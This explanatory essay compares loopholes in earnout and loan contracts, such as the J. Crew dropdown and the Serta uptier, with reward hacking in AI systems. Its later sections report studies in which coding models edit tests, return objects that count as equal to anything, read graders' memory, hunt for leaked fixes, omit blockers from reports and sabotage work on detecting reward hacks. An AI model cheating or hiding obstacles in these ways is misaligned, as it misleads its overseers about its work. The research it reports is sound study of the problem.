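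Under an amendment OpenAI and Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. They still have to count OpenAI's revenue, but the payments no longer depend on how anyone defines general intelligence.

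## How do contract drafters respond, and do their changes work?

Lawyers who read about a lost earnout usually add language to their next contract to close the gap. The sellers of the water-testing company could choose from at least ten such additions.

| Repair | Sample wording | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | "The parties shall calculate EBITDA as in Schedule 1, which prevails over any general definition." | Arguments about what an abstract definition covers |
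| Fixed accounting methods | "The Company shall count its oldest materials first, whatever method the Buyer uses elsewhere." | A change of method after closing |
| List of excluded items | "EBITDA excludes head-office charges and any employee benefit introduced after closing." | New costs that the sellers never expected |
| Limits on transfers between affiliates | "The Company shall charge affiliates the price it charges unrelated customers." | Moving profit to a sister company |
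| Separate books | "The Buyer shall keep separate monthly accounts for the Company and send them to the Sellers." | Results that nobody can disentangle |
| Graduated payment | "The Buyer shall pay $5 for each $1 of EBITDA above $2 million." | A huge gain from a tiny change at a threshold |
| Cap | "The total payment shall not exceed $5 million." | Unlimited gains from inflating the result |
| Catch-up period | "If EBITDA for both years totals $4.4 million, the Buyer shall pay any installment missed in the first." | Moving profit between years |
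| Early payment | "If the Buyer sells the Company, it shall pay the Sellers $4 million within ten days." | Disposing of the business before the result is known |
| Buyout right | "The Buyer may end the earnout at any time by paying $4.5 million." | Years of conflict over a business the buyer wants to absorb |

A recent Delaware case suggests how much these clauses could cover. Three founders sold their nuclear pharmacy business to PharmaLogic in January 2021 for $30 million plus an earnout. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the contract promised $6.6 million if EBITDA was at least $7 million but below $7.5 million, and PharmaLogic reported EBITDA of $6.8 million. The sellers say PharmaLogic recorded much more bad debt, began matching employees' retirement contributions, paid sales bonuses, and switched to a supplier that cost over $170,000 more. They also say it stopped keeping accounts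 for each site. In July 2026 a judge let their main claim proceed, without deciding whether PharmaLogic had acted to avoid the payment.

Fixed accounting methods might have settled the argument about bad debt, a list of excluded items could have covered the retirement contributions, and separate books would have preserved the site accounts. None of the ten repairs deals with the new supplier. The sellers could have asked for a veto over supplier changes, but a buyer may have good reasons to switch. A buyer that needs permission each time will probably pay less for the company.

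A graduated payment would have reduced what was at stake near the threshold. Suppose PharmaLogic owed nothing below $7 million of EBITDA, so that falling $200,000 short cost the sellers the whole $6.6 million. If the payment had instead risen evenly from zero at $6 million of EBITDA to $6.6 million at $7 million, the sellers would have received $5.28 million and lost only $1.32 million. But the buyer would then have saved $6.60 for every dollar of EBITDA it removed anywhere in that range, even in years when the result was well below $7 million.

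Other repairs also change incentives in ways their drafters may not want. A catch-up period works well against a buyer who shifts profit from one earnout year to the next. Suppose the buyer owes $2.5 million for each of two years in which EBITDA reaches $2.2 million, and the company is heading for $2.3 million in both. The buyer could delay $200,000 of profit until the second year, report $2.1 million and then $2.5 million, and avoid one payment. With the catch-up clause it would owe both, because the total is still $4.6 million, above the combined target of $4.4 million. But the buyer could still gain by delaying orders past the end of the second year.

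A fixed early payment benefits sellers whose earnout would have paid nothing, and it can save money for a buyer that expected to owe $5 million. A buyout right favors the buyer, who will use it only when the earnout is likely to cost more than the buyout price. If an earnout is equally likely to pay $1 million or $5 million, it is worth $3 million on average. If the buyer can end it for $3 million after learning the outcome, the sellers will receive either $1 million or $3 million, and the average falls to $2 million. Sellers who grant this right should insist on a price close to the maximum.

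Krafton and the studio's sellers had also agreed that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle the injured side to a court order. The clause helped the sellers get Gill reinstated rather than wait for damages, so Kamkar (2026), in *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus On Earn Outs*, advises other sellers to negotiate for one.

Recent figures suggest that sellers have been getting fewer promises about the buyer's conduct. In SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025), the share of deals in which the buyer promised commercially reasonable efforts toward at least one milestone fell from 76% in 2022 to 49% in 2024 in life sciences, and from 29% to 10% in other industries. Buyers may have become wary of a standard that judges interpret years later, but the decline had begun by 2023, before the 2024 trial rulings against Alexion and J&J. Earnouts also remain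 short. Fasken reports that 23% lasted a year or less and 38% between one and two years. A short earnout limits how long the buyer can interfere, but it also gives the sellers less time to reach the target.

These surveys count clauses but don't compare how much sellers collected with and without them. Researchers have better evidence from loans, where they can read thousands of contracts and see what lenders charged.

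### Fixing the accounting rules

A company can sometimes bring a covenant ratio within its limit by changing an accounting method, as the water-testing company could by switching inventory methods. A lender can prevent this by requiring the borrower to ignore voluntary accounting changes when it calculates the ratio. The lender can also require the borrower to ignore mandatory changes, which come from the body that writes the accounting rules.

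Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002), in *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts*, estimated that interest rates were 0.84 percentage points lower when the loan contract excluded voluntary accounting changes and 0.71 points lower when it excluded mandatory ones. On the water-testing company's $8 million loan, differences of that size would come to $67,200 and $56,800 a year. They conclude that borrowers will pay a good deal more interest for flexibility that may help them avoid violations.

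Borrowers may also be paying to avoid keeping two sets of records, one under the current accounting rules and one under the rules in the contract. This probably explains more of the price for mandatory changes than for voluntary ones, since borrowers don't choose when mandatory changes happen.

*Contracting on GAAP Changes* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2017) finds that borrowers and lenders became more likely to exclude GAAP changes from their covenants between 1994 and 2012. This trend was associated with signs that rule-makers were giving more weight to relevance and international harmonization, perhaps at the expense of lenders' needs. Borrowers facing more uncertainty also moved toward excluding changes, but they were more likely than others to let their covenants follow them, so a fixed rule doesn't seem to suit everyone equally well.

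Many bond contracts don't address changes in accounting rules. Analysis Group's *Keeping covenants* describes a study of 89 large American companies, about 85% of which said that a new rule had made them change how they accounted for the cost of issuing debt. Most of their bond contracts had no guidance on how such a change should affect debt limits. *Corporate investment and changes in GAAP* examined 49 accounting rule changes and found that they affected investment, especially research spending, at companies whose covenants depended on the changed rules.

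Zhu (2020) notes that permanently freezing the accounting rules forces the borrower to keep several sets of books and to forgo any improvement in the rules. Many loans now use a compromise in which covenants follow new rules unless the borrower or lender asks for a freeze, and the two sides must then renegotiate in good faith. *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu 2024) found that this compromise produced fewer false alarms and missed violations. Zhu's dissertation, *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency*, adds that the benefit weakens during financial crises and when the two sides want different rules. Those are also the times when a borrower has most to gain from a favorable rule.

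### J. Crew moves its brands

Loan agreements also offer an unusually clear example of a gap that borrowers exploited and lenders then tried to close. In December 2016 the clothing retailer J. Crew began moving its brands out of its lenders' collateral, the property they could claim if it failed to repay. Buccola and Nini (2024) explain how in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*.

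The loan agreement let J. Crew create an unrestricted subsidiary, a company it owned but its lenders had agreed to treat largely as an outsider. Once the brands belonged to the subsidiary, they no longer backed the old loan and could back new debt. J. Crew then exchanged the new debt for unsecured notes that were coming due. The noteholders, who had ranked behind the lenders, now had first claim on the brands.

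Loan agreements usually limit how much value a borrower can transfer in such a move, now known as a dropdown, but the limit often depends on the borrower's own good-faith valuation. Buccola and Nini point out that a borrower that undervalued its intellectual property could move $500 million of it under a $100 million limit.

Buccola and Nini read 664 loan agreements signed between January 2016 and June 2022 to see how lenders responded. About half the loans allowed unrestricted subsidiaries throughout the period, and the limits did not shrink. Instead, lenders began blocking transfers of important intellectual property. These blocks were rare until mid-2020, when five troubled companies used dropdowns involving intellectual property within a few months. By 2022, most new loans that allowed unrestricted subsidiaries had such a block.

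### Serta and the "open market"

In June 2020 the mattress maker Serta Simmons lowered some lenders' repayment priority without moving any assets. Lawyers call this kind of deal an uptier. The borrower offers a favored majority of its lenders a new loan that will be repaid first, and that majority votes to change the old loan agreement to permit it.

Buccola and Nini give a simplified example. Lender A holds $20 million of a loan and lender B holds $30 million, which is enough to approve changes. B lends another $40 million and exchanges its old loan, ending up with $70 million of debt that ranks ahead of A's. The next table shows what each would recover if the borrower failed and its collateral was worth $75 million.

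| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | $20 million | $70 million |
| Recovery if all the debt ranked equally | $16.7 million | $58.3 million |
| Recovery after the uptier | $5 million | $70 million |

Loan agreements normally require lenders to share repayments in proportion to what they hold, which should make it impossible to reward B alone. Serta's agreement had an exception for "open market purchases" of its loans, which Serta used to buy back the favored lenders' loans with $875 million of the new debt. Those lenders also provided $200 million of new money.

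A bankruptcy judge approved the deal in 2023, but on December 31, 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not an open market purchase. Restructuring GlobalView's *US Fifth Circuit Puts Serta Simmons Uptier Transaction to Bed* (2025) explains that Serta should have bought on the market where investors trade such loans instead of approaching chosen lenders privately. Under Serta's reading, almost any voluntary purchase would have qualified. Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Serta Simmons Uptier Violated Credit Agreement* (2025) reports that the court sent the excluded lenders' claims back to the bankruptcy court. By August 2026 the bankruptcy court had awarded them a substantial cash judgment, according to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026).

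Drafters moved much faster than the courts. In Buccola and Nini's sample, about 40% of loans from before Serta's deal already blocked uptiers. That share rose to about 75% within a year and over 85% by mid-2022. The main change was a clause requiring the consent of every lender, or every affected lender, before a loan could drop in rank. About 10% of loans had this clause before the deal and about 70% by mid-2022.

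### What borrowers tried next

A clause added to new loans doesn't protect lenders who hold old ones. Miller (2026), in *Lens on Loopholes Q1'26 Update*, found that on March 31, 2026, 34.2% of the loans in a widely used American index still let a majority of lenders push the others down in rank (an uptier). The share was 29.3% among loans trading below 90 cents on the dollar, whose borrowers have the most reason to try an uptier. New loans look better protected. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) describes the J. Crew and Serta blockers as nearly standard in loans from the first half of 2026.

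Uptiers have nevertheless continued. Covenant Review's *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026) counted 47 out-of-court debt deals of this general kind in 2025, up from 8 in 2022, and 37 of the 47 included an uptier. The Fifth Circuit had interpreted one exception, so borrowers could look for other ways to exchange only some lenders' debt. According to the law firm Cahill (2025), new loans in 2025 generally did not restrict those exchanges. Lenders had blocked the loss of rank but still allowed selective buybacks, perhaps because an ordinary buyback at a discount can benefit both sides.

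Lenders also began signing cooperation agreements, in which they promise to negotiate as a group so that the borrower can't offer a private deal to some of them. Borrowers answered with clauses prohibiting such agreements. The harshest clause Covenant Review found, in a November 2025 loan to a subsidiary of the cable company Optimum Communications, takes away a lender's right to repayment if the lender joins a cooperation agreement. Investors have forced borrowers to drop nearly all the other clauses.

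Some lenders now want an omnibus blocker, a single clause that prohibits all "liability management transactions". Covenant Review notes that the clause's protection depends on how the contract defines that term, which is hard to do. Some lenders may even prefer to leave the borrower free to make these deals, if they expect to be in the favored majority next time.

It is therefore hard to say how well the blockers work. Many of the companies doing these deals borrowed before the clauses became common, and a healthy borrower with a blocker may never have wanted an uptier. The strongest evidence is indirect. Lenders turned down at least three attempts to borrow without the usual protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Gets Pushback on J Crew Style Loopholes* (2025), so they apparently think the clauses are worth having.

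### How fast do contracts change?

Loan drafters responded to Serta within a year, but other contracts have changed at very different speeds. Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley (2022), in *Contractual Evolution*, tracked several clauses in 2,141 merger agreements worth more than $100 million each, signed between 2000 and 2020.

| Clause | What changed around it | How drafters responded |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of New York courts | The Supreme Court narrowed access to courts without such a clause | Use rose from about 13% to over 50% of agreements |
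| Statement that executives face no harassment allegations | The #MeToo movement | The first appeared in March 2018, and 39 deals had one within a year |
| Pandemic exception to the buyer's right to withdraw | The 2009 flu and then COVID-19 | Use grew slowly, then reached over a third of deals in 2020 |
| Option to buy enough new shares to force out remaining shareholders | A 2013 Delaware law made it largely unnecessary | A standard clause almost disappeared |
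| Terms on national-security review | Officials reviewed more foreign purchases | Use varied from year to year with little overall trend |

The last row may show lawyers fitting the clause to each deal, since they can usually tell in advance whether a foreign buyer will face a review. The increase in the New York figures began in 2010, before the Supreme Court ruled in 2011, so the ruling can't have started it. An earlier study by Nyarko also found no comparable response in commercial contracts generally.

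Other research has found that drafters keep some clauses long after lawyers learn of their flaws. Buccola and Nini cite work by Mitu Gulati, Robert Scott and others, who found that drafters of government bonds kept terms that had become risky, and a study with a similar finding for corporate bonds. The difference between loans and bonds appears in Europe too. Spence, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers*, found some form of J. Crew protection in 89% of loans for buyouts and full refinancings in 2025 but only 44% of high-yield bonds.

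Drafters may fix a flaw quickly when they stand to lose from it. In 2020 Citibank, which was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, accidentally paid lenders the full amount owed, and a judge let them keep it. Loan agreements soon required lenders to return mistaken payments. Administrative agents such as Citibank help draft these agreements, so they could protect themselves. The response to Serta is more impressive because it protected many scattered lenders who took no part in the negotiations.

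Buccola and Nini argue that, since lenders could fix the Serta problem so quickly, the survival of unrestricted subsidiaries suggests that these are worth allowing, at least for some borrowers. A growing company, for example, may have good reasons to finance a new business separately. But borrowers with private equity owners were much less likely to face a ban on unrestricted subsidiaries than other borrowers (30% versus 57%), which could reflect bargaining power as well as efficiency. Miller's figures also fit a bargaining power explanation. Among companies owned by Blackstone, 90.3% of loans still allowed a majority to push other lenders down the repayment order, compared with 13.3% for Platinum Equity.

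Earnout drafters probably learn more slowly than loan drafters, because earnout contracts rarely become public unless someone sues. A founder who sells only one company can't apply the lesson to a later contract, though the founder's lawyers can. Jennejohn and colleagues also point out that lawyers usually negotiate these terms after their clients have agreed on the price. By then a seller can't easily offer a discount in return for better protection.

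### Why leave a term vague?

Precise clauses cost money to write, and most of them will never matter. Robert Scott and George Triantis, in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), describe a choice between spending on drafting and spending on litigation. A vague term such as "reasonable efforts" saves work at signing but costs more to apply in court, although the judge has the advantage of knowing what happened.

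Suppose it would cost $20,000 to negotiate what happens to the earnout if a flood closes the water-testing factory. If there is a 2% chance of a lawsuit over a flood, and vague wording would make that lawsuit cost $400,000 more, leaving the wording vague costs only $8,000 on average. Negotiating is more worthwhile if a lawsuit is likely or if drafters can reuse the clause in hundreds of deals.

Albert Choi and George Triantis argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) that the expense of proving a vague term can be useful because it discourages weak claims. Their main example is the clause that lets a buyer abandon a merger if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". Contracts generally leave "material" undefined, and Jennejohn and colleagues recount that until 2018 no buyer had persuaded Delaware's Court of Chancery that such an effect had occurred. A buyer who merely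 regrets the price therefore has reason to hesitate before going to court.

The same reasoning could apply to an earnout. Suppose the buyer promises "reasonable marketing support", a lawsuit would cost the sellers $1.5 million, and they have a 60% chance of winning. Suing would make sense over a $5 million loss but not over a $1 million loss. If the buyer had instead promised to spend exactly $1 million on marketing, the sellers could cheaply sue over a $20,000 shortfall, even if it made no difference to sales. But high legal costs deter justified small claims as well as trivial ones.

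### Does more detail help?

Adding detail can weaken a contract if it makes an omission look deliberate. In November 2019 the luxury goods company LVMH agreed to buy the jeweler Tiffany for $16.2 billion. The contract listed events that would not entitle LVMH to withdraw, including certain natural and political disasters, but did not mention pandemics. When COVID-19 closed Tiffany's stores, LVMH argued that the list was so careful that the parties must have left pandemics out on purpose. The companies settled before a court decided, and Tiffany's shareholders accepted about half a billion dollars less.

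The PharmaLogic sellers lost a claim for tax refunds on similar grounds. Their contract dealt with taxes at length but gave them no right to refunds, and the judge would not add one. Auris's shareholders also lost their largest award because their contract named the 510(k) route so precisely.

Defining the metric in detail does little to control what the buyer does. When Medtronic bought the insulin pen maker Companion Medical, it promised the sellers more money if Medtronic sold at least 85,000 pens at an average price of $400. Kamkar reports that the contract gave Medtronic "sole and absolute discretion" over the business, provided it did not act primarily to frustrate the payment. Despite the precise sales target, the sellers' case failed before trial because they could not adequately allege that frustrating the payment was Medtronic's main purpose.

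Older loan agreements usually barred borrowers from buying back their own loans, which also blocked uptiers by accident. Drafters later added exceptions to let borrowers buy at a discount, as bond issuers could, and the Serta dispute arose when the company relied on one of those exceptions for an uptier. Most of the loans that were safe from uptiers before 2020 had kept the older, broader ban.

The repair that followed was also blunt. It prohibited any method of lowering a loan's rank without the affected lenders' consent, so drafters did not have to predict the next one. A similar approach could work for some earnout problems, because a clause excluding every charge from an affiliate is harder to evade than a list of ten charges. But it would also exclude the cost of real services. If the buyer's payroll staff replaced two of the water-testing company's employees, the sellers would collect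 five times the saving in wages while the buyer did the work for free.

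## How do AI systems exploit their rewards and tests?

Lenders could rewrite their contracts after Serta's deal because they had seen what the company did. AI developers may discover a gap in a reward function only after a model has learned to exploit it during training. Researchers know most about this behavior in models that write software, because a program can score the work automatically and the model leaves a record of every command it runs.

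### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or another model, but for coding it is usually a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the common arrangement. Developers give the model a copy of a public project as it was before programmers fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug. The model earns the reward if its version passes tests that it can't see.

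Suppose a task asks for a function that reports whether a whole number is prime, and the grader tests it on 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10. A function that calls 2 and every odd number prime would pass all five tests, although it is wrong about 9. It earns the same score as a correct function, so training makes the model more likely to write either one. Scoring well on the literal terms of a reward or test while missing its purpose is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

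A shortcut has the largest advantage on hard tasks. Let *h* be the chance that an honest attempt passes, and suppose the shortcut always passes. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds that the model takes the shortcut by *e*^(1 − *h*), where *e* is about 2.72. The table assumes that the model initially takes the shortcut in 2% of attempts.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Odds of the shortcut multiply each round by | Share of attempts using the shortcut after ten rounds |
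|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.65 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.46 | 99% |

In real training, the model's honest skill also improves, and a habit it picks up on hard tasks may carry over to easy ones. But developers have a reason to train on tasks like those in the middle row. Gui explains that a model learns little from a task it always passes or always fails, so the useful tasks are those it passes only sometimes.

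An evaluation can use the same tasks and tests as training, but it measures a finished model and doesn't change it. A faulty evaluation therefore misleads the people who rely on the score, rather than changing how the model behaves as a faulty reward does. For the same reason, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, treats cheating on its tests as evidence of something the model learned earlier, when cheating did earn a reward.

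### Three causes

The incorrect prime-number function passes its five tests because they don't fully define a prime number. A model can also manipulate the grader rather than exploit gaps in the definition.

| Cause | In the prime-number task | In an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is wrong | The function calls 2 and every odd number prime | Models looked for an existing fix to copy |
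| The grader can be deceived | The function returns an object that the computer treats as equal to any answer | OpenAI's model o3 did this to avoid a long calculation |
| The grader can be altered | The model edits the test file to accept anything | o3 replaced a scoring program with one that always gave full marks |

Writing more tests would help with the first problem but not the other two. If the function's output counts as equal to every answer, it will pass any number of tests.

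Copying an existing fix is an unusual exploit because the copied code may be perfectly good. A customer who only wants the bug gone loses nothing. But the definition of success is wrong for a developer who wants to teach or measure the ability to repair code, because the test also rewards finding someone else's repair.

### Looking for a fix that isn't there

Gui gave nine coding models 20 hard tasks from a private collection. The tasks came from three large public projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg, and LLVM, which programmers use to build compilers. Each model tried each task three times. It could read the code and propose a fix but not change anything. To keep the models from finding existing answers, Gui had removed every later version of the project from the files, cut off the network, and kept other software on the machine to a minimum.

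Nearly every model searched for one anyway. Gui ranks the searches by how far they went beyond normal work. In the mildest, models looked for later versions of the project. In more serious ones, they looked for deleted material in the raw storage of git, the system that records a project's history. In the most serious, they searched the rest of the computer for hidden tests or another copy of the code.

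The models differed greatly in how often they made suspicious searches. Ten of the tasks came from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects. One of these was a build failure where searching the installed software was a normal part of the job. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious search on eight of the other nine tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code made none on those nine. Claude Opus 4.8 searched only on the build failure. Gui did not test OpenAI's models.

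Task difficulty also affected whether models searched for an existing fix, as one would expect from how they are trained. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting a malformed email address and adding a standard label to an image format. On a harder task, a timing error in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that such benchmarks often start from a full copy of the project. It then looked for the later fix in git's storage, on the network and across the disk. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's programmers had fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download their code. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had, so a model may search for an answer even when it can produce one itself.

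Gui designed the experiment so that none of these attempts could succeed. As evidence that such attempts can succeed elsewhere, Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes a code editor. It found that one leading model had retrieved an existing fix in most of the benchmark tasks it passed. The model's score fell substantially after Cursor blocked its access to the project history and the web.

Gui's classification is debatable. A programmer fixing a Linux bug might sensibly check whether someone has already fixed it, so Gui gives the lowest rank to looking for newer versions. Searching the whole disk for hidden tests is much harder to defend.

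Gui believes the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that accidentally contained them. That would explain why the models keep searching when there is nothing to find, but Gui did not observe the training. The models might also have learned from human programmers' writing that old commits and cached files are good places to look. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of one model, one with leaked answers and one without, and giving both the same sealed tasks.

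### How often does it happen on ordinary tasks?

Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often models cheat in general. METR covered a broader range of work in 2025, when it tested an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks that it had tried to make hard to cheat on. On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

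METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to that possibility. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR connected the model to different tools.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and a grading program would time the routine and compare its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the grading program's memory for the correct answer and returned it instead of computing it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the routine seemed to take almost no time.

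Many older examples of specification gaming involved systems that had no idea what their designers wanted, but such ignorance does not explain o3's behavior well. When METR showed o3 the plan for the graphics routine and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it consistently answered yes. These answers show that o3 could recognize the problem when asked, but not that it considered the user's intention while writing the code.

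The true rates of cheating may be higher than METR's figures, because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught. METR inspected unusually high scores and had another model read the transcripts. On runs by an older Claude model, the score check found three cases and the transcript review found four. Two cases were found by both, so the methods found five in total. If they missed cases independently of each other, a standard estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. With so few cases, the true total could easily be larger.

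METR paid human testers for high scores and knew of only one who had used a comparable trick. But the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives more recent figures for ordinary work, from the company's tests of its own products. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misconduct, so the number of reward hacks could have fallen by more or less than half.

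### Tasks built to tempt

Cheating on ordinary tasks can be rare and hard to recognize, so researchers also build tasks that invite it. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their permitted targets when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The drop from 48% to zero is much larger than the halving of flags in the Codex simulation. The comparison is rough because the two tests count different things, but training can remove a behavior in the situations a developer thought to test and reduce it less elsewhere.

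In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used tasks that no program could pass while following the task description. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large projects, and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. In the prime-number example, a changed test would require the function to report that 7 is not prime. They told the model not to edit the tests, though it could, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. The model had up to ten tries.

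With one test changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Every pass broke the instructions, but some may not have been deliberate cheating. Bug reports are often vague, so a model could take the changed test as a clarification of what the programmers wanted. Zhong and colleagues' other version rules out this explanation because it keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

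Some models passed two contradictory tests by writing a function that counted its calls, then returned the first test's answer on the first call and the second test's answer on the second. Models also wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests, returned objects that counted as equal to anything, or edited the test file. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods. Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated.

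These percentages depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. On LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

In a third kind of test, researchers plant a loophole in a task that a model could also complete honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 coding environments, with 2,225 recorded attempts. Because the researchers know where the loophole is, a program can detect whether a model used it, so nobody has to judge what counts as cheating. The method can't find loopholes that the researchers didn't plant.

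| Source | Model | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Early o3 | Ordinary software tasks | Cheated in 0.7% of runs |
| METR | Early o3 | One ordinary AI research task | Cheated in every run |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated ordinary coding work | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Built to tempt | Exceeded its permission in 48% of cases |
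| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Built to tempt | Exceeded its permission in 0% of cases |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Built to tempt, large projects, one changed test | Cheated on 76% of tasks |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Built to tempt, short problems, one changed test | Cheated on 2.9% of tasks |

A rate from the tempting tasks is useful for comparing models under the same pressure, but it doesn't show how often customers will encounter the behavior, because most customers don't ask for impossible things. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes any of these rates a less certain guide to ordinary use.

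### Leaving out the obstacle

A model can earn a good score without tampering with the tests if the grader believes its account of the work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales files, but the June file is missing. The model could summarize eleven months and mention the gap, or write a polished report on the whole year that doesn't mention it. A grader who doesn't open the files would probably prefer the second report.

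OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a problem of this kind. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls this behavior "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

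OpenAI's finding describes what the models did but doesn't establish that a reward taught them to do it. The year before, METR had suggested how a reward could. When a person or another model grades the answers, training favors whatever convinces the grader that an answer is good, and leaving out a failure can make an answer more convincing. The added instructions worked, so the models were able to report obstacles. That result is consistent with either a learned habit of concealment or a poor sense of what users want to hear about.

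In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that similar scores on the other tests are reassuring, expecting evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. On this view, a model that scores the same as its predecessor is further from meeting the challenge.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to edit test files could just be a worse programmer. In 2025, METR raised the more troubling possibility that rewarding hacks in training favors models that scheme over models that follow their developers' intentions.

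In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

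The training never rewarded sabotage, so the model must have generalized from the cheating. One explanation is that a model that repeatedly does what its developers forbid starts to act like the kind of character who would do such things. The experiment supports this explanation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misconduct mostly did not spread.

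MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating easy to learn by supplying the documents and choosing the vulnerable environments. Their experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it does in normal training, where a model has to discover the tricks itself and developers remove many of the loopholes they find. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled that training, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

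### Points for doing nothing

Some benchmarks give high scores to systems that make no attempt to exploit them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. One test, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for a change that the airline's rules forbid, so a good agent refuses and leaves the booking unchanged. Because the grader checks the booking records, an agent that returns an empty response can pass these tasks too. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

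Unchanged records are the correct result when an agent should refuse a request, but they are also the result of doing nothing, so a test that checks only for unchanged records defines success wrongly. This also makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. If an agent passes 50% of the tasks, 38 of those 50 points could come from tasks that an empty response would also pass.

Zhu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-checked tasks, had too few tests to catch some incorrect fixes. They estimated that such flaws can make a benchmark misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% might appear as 40%.

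Gui reports that a larger audit in 2026, using a system called BenchJack, found exploitable flaws in nearly all the agent benchmarks it examined. A flaw doesn't prove that any model has exploited it, just as a loose covenant doesn't prove that a borrower has moved its assets. Showing that a model exploited a flaw requires reading what the model did, as METR and Gui did, or closing the loophole and seeing whether the score falls, as Cursor did.

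Even if the test environment has no gaps, a model can pass by reproducing a fix it saw in its training data. Gui does not count this as cheating, because the model takes nothing from the test environment. But the score then measures recall rather than the skill readers expect it to measure. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because of this kind of contamination.

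## How far does a reward function resemble a contract?

A model that passes five tests with a wrong function keeps to the terms but misses their purpose, as does a buyer who sells the acquired company's product under another name. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers can't write a complete reward function for largely the same reasons that people can't write a complete contract.

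| Why the terms are incomplete | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the circumstance | A flood closes the water-testing factory | A boat in a racing game scores more by circling than by finishing |
| Covering it would cost too much | A flood clause costs more to negotiate than it is likely to save | Tests for every possible input would take too long to write |
| Nobody can verify it | A judge can't tell how hard a manager tried | No program can reliably score how considerately a car drives |
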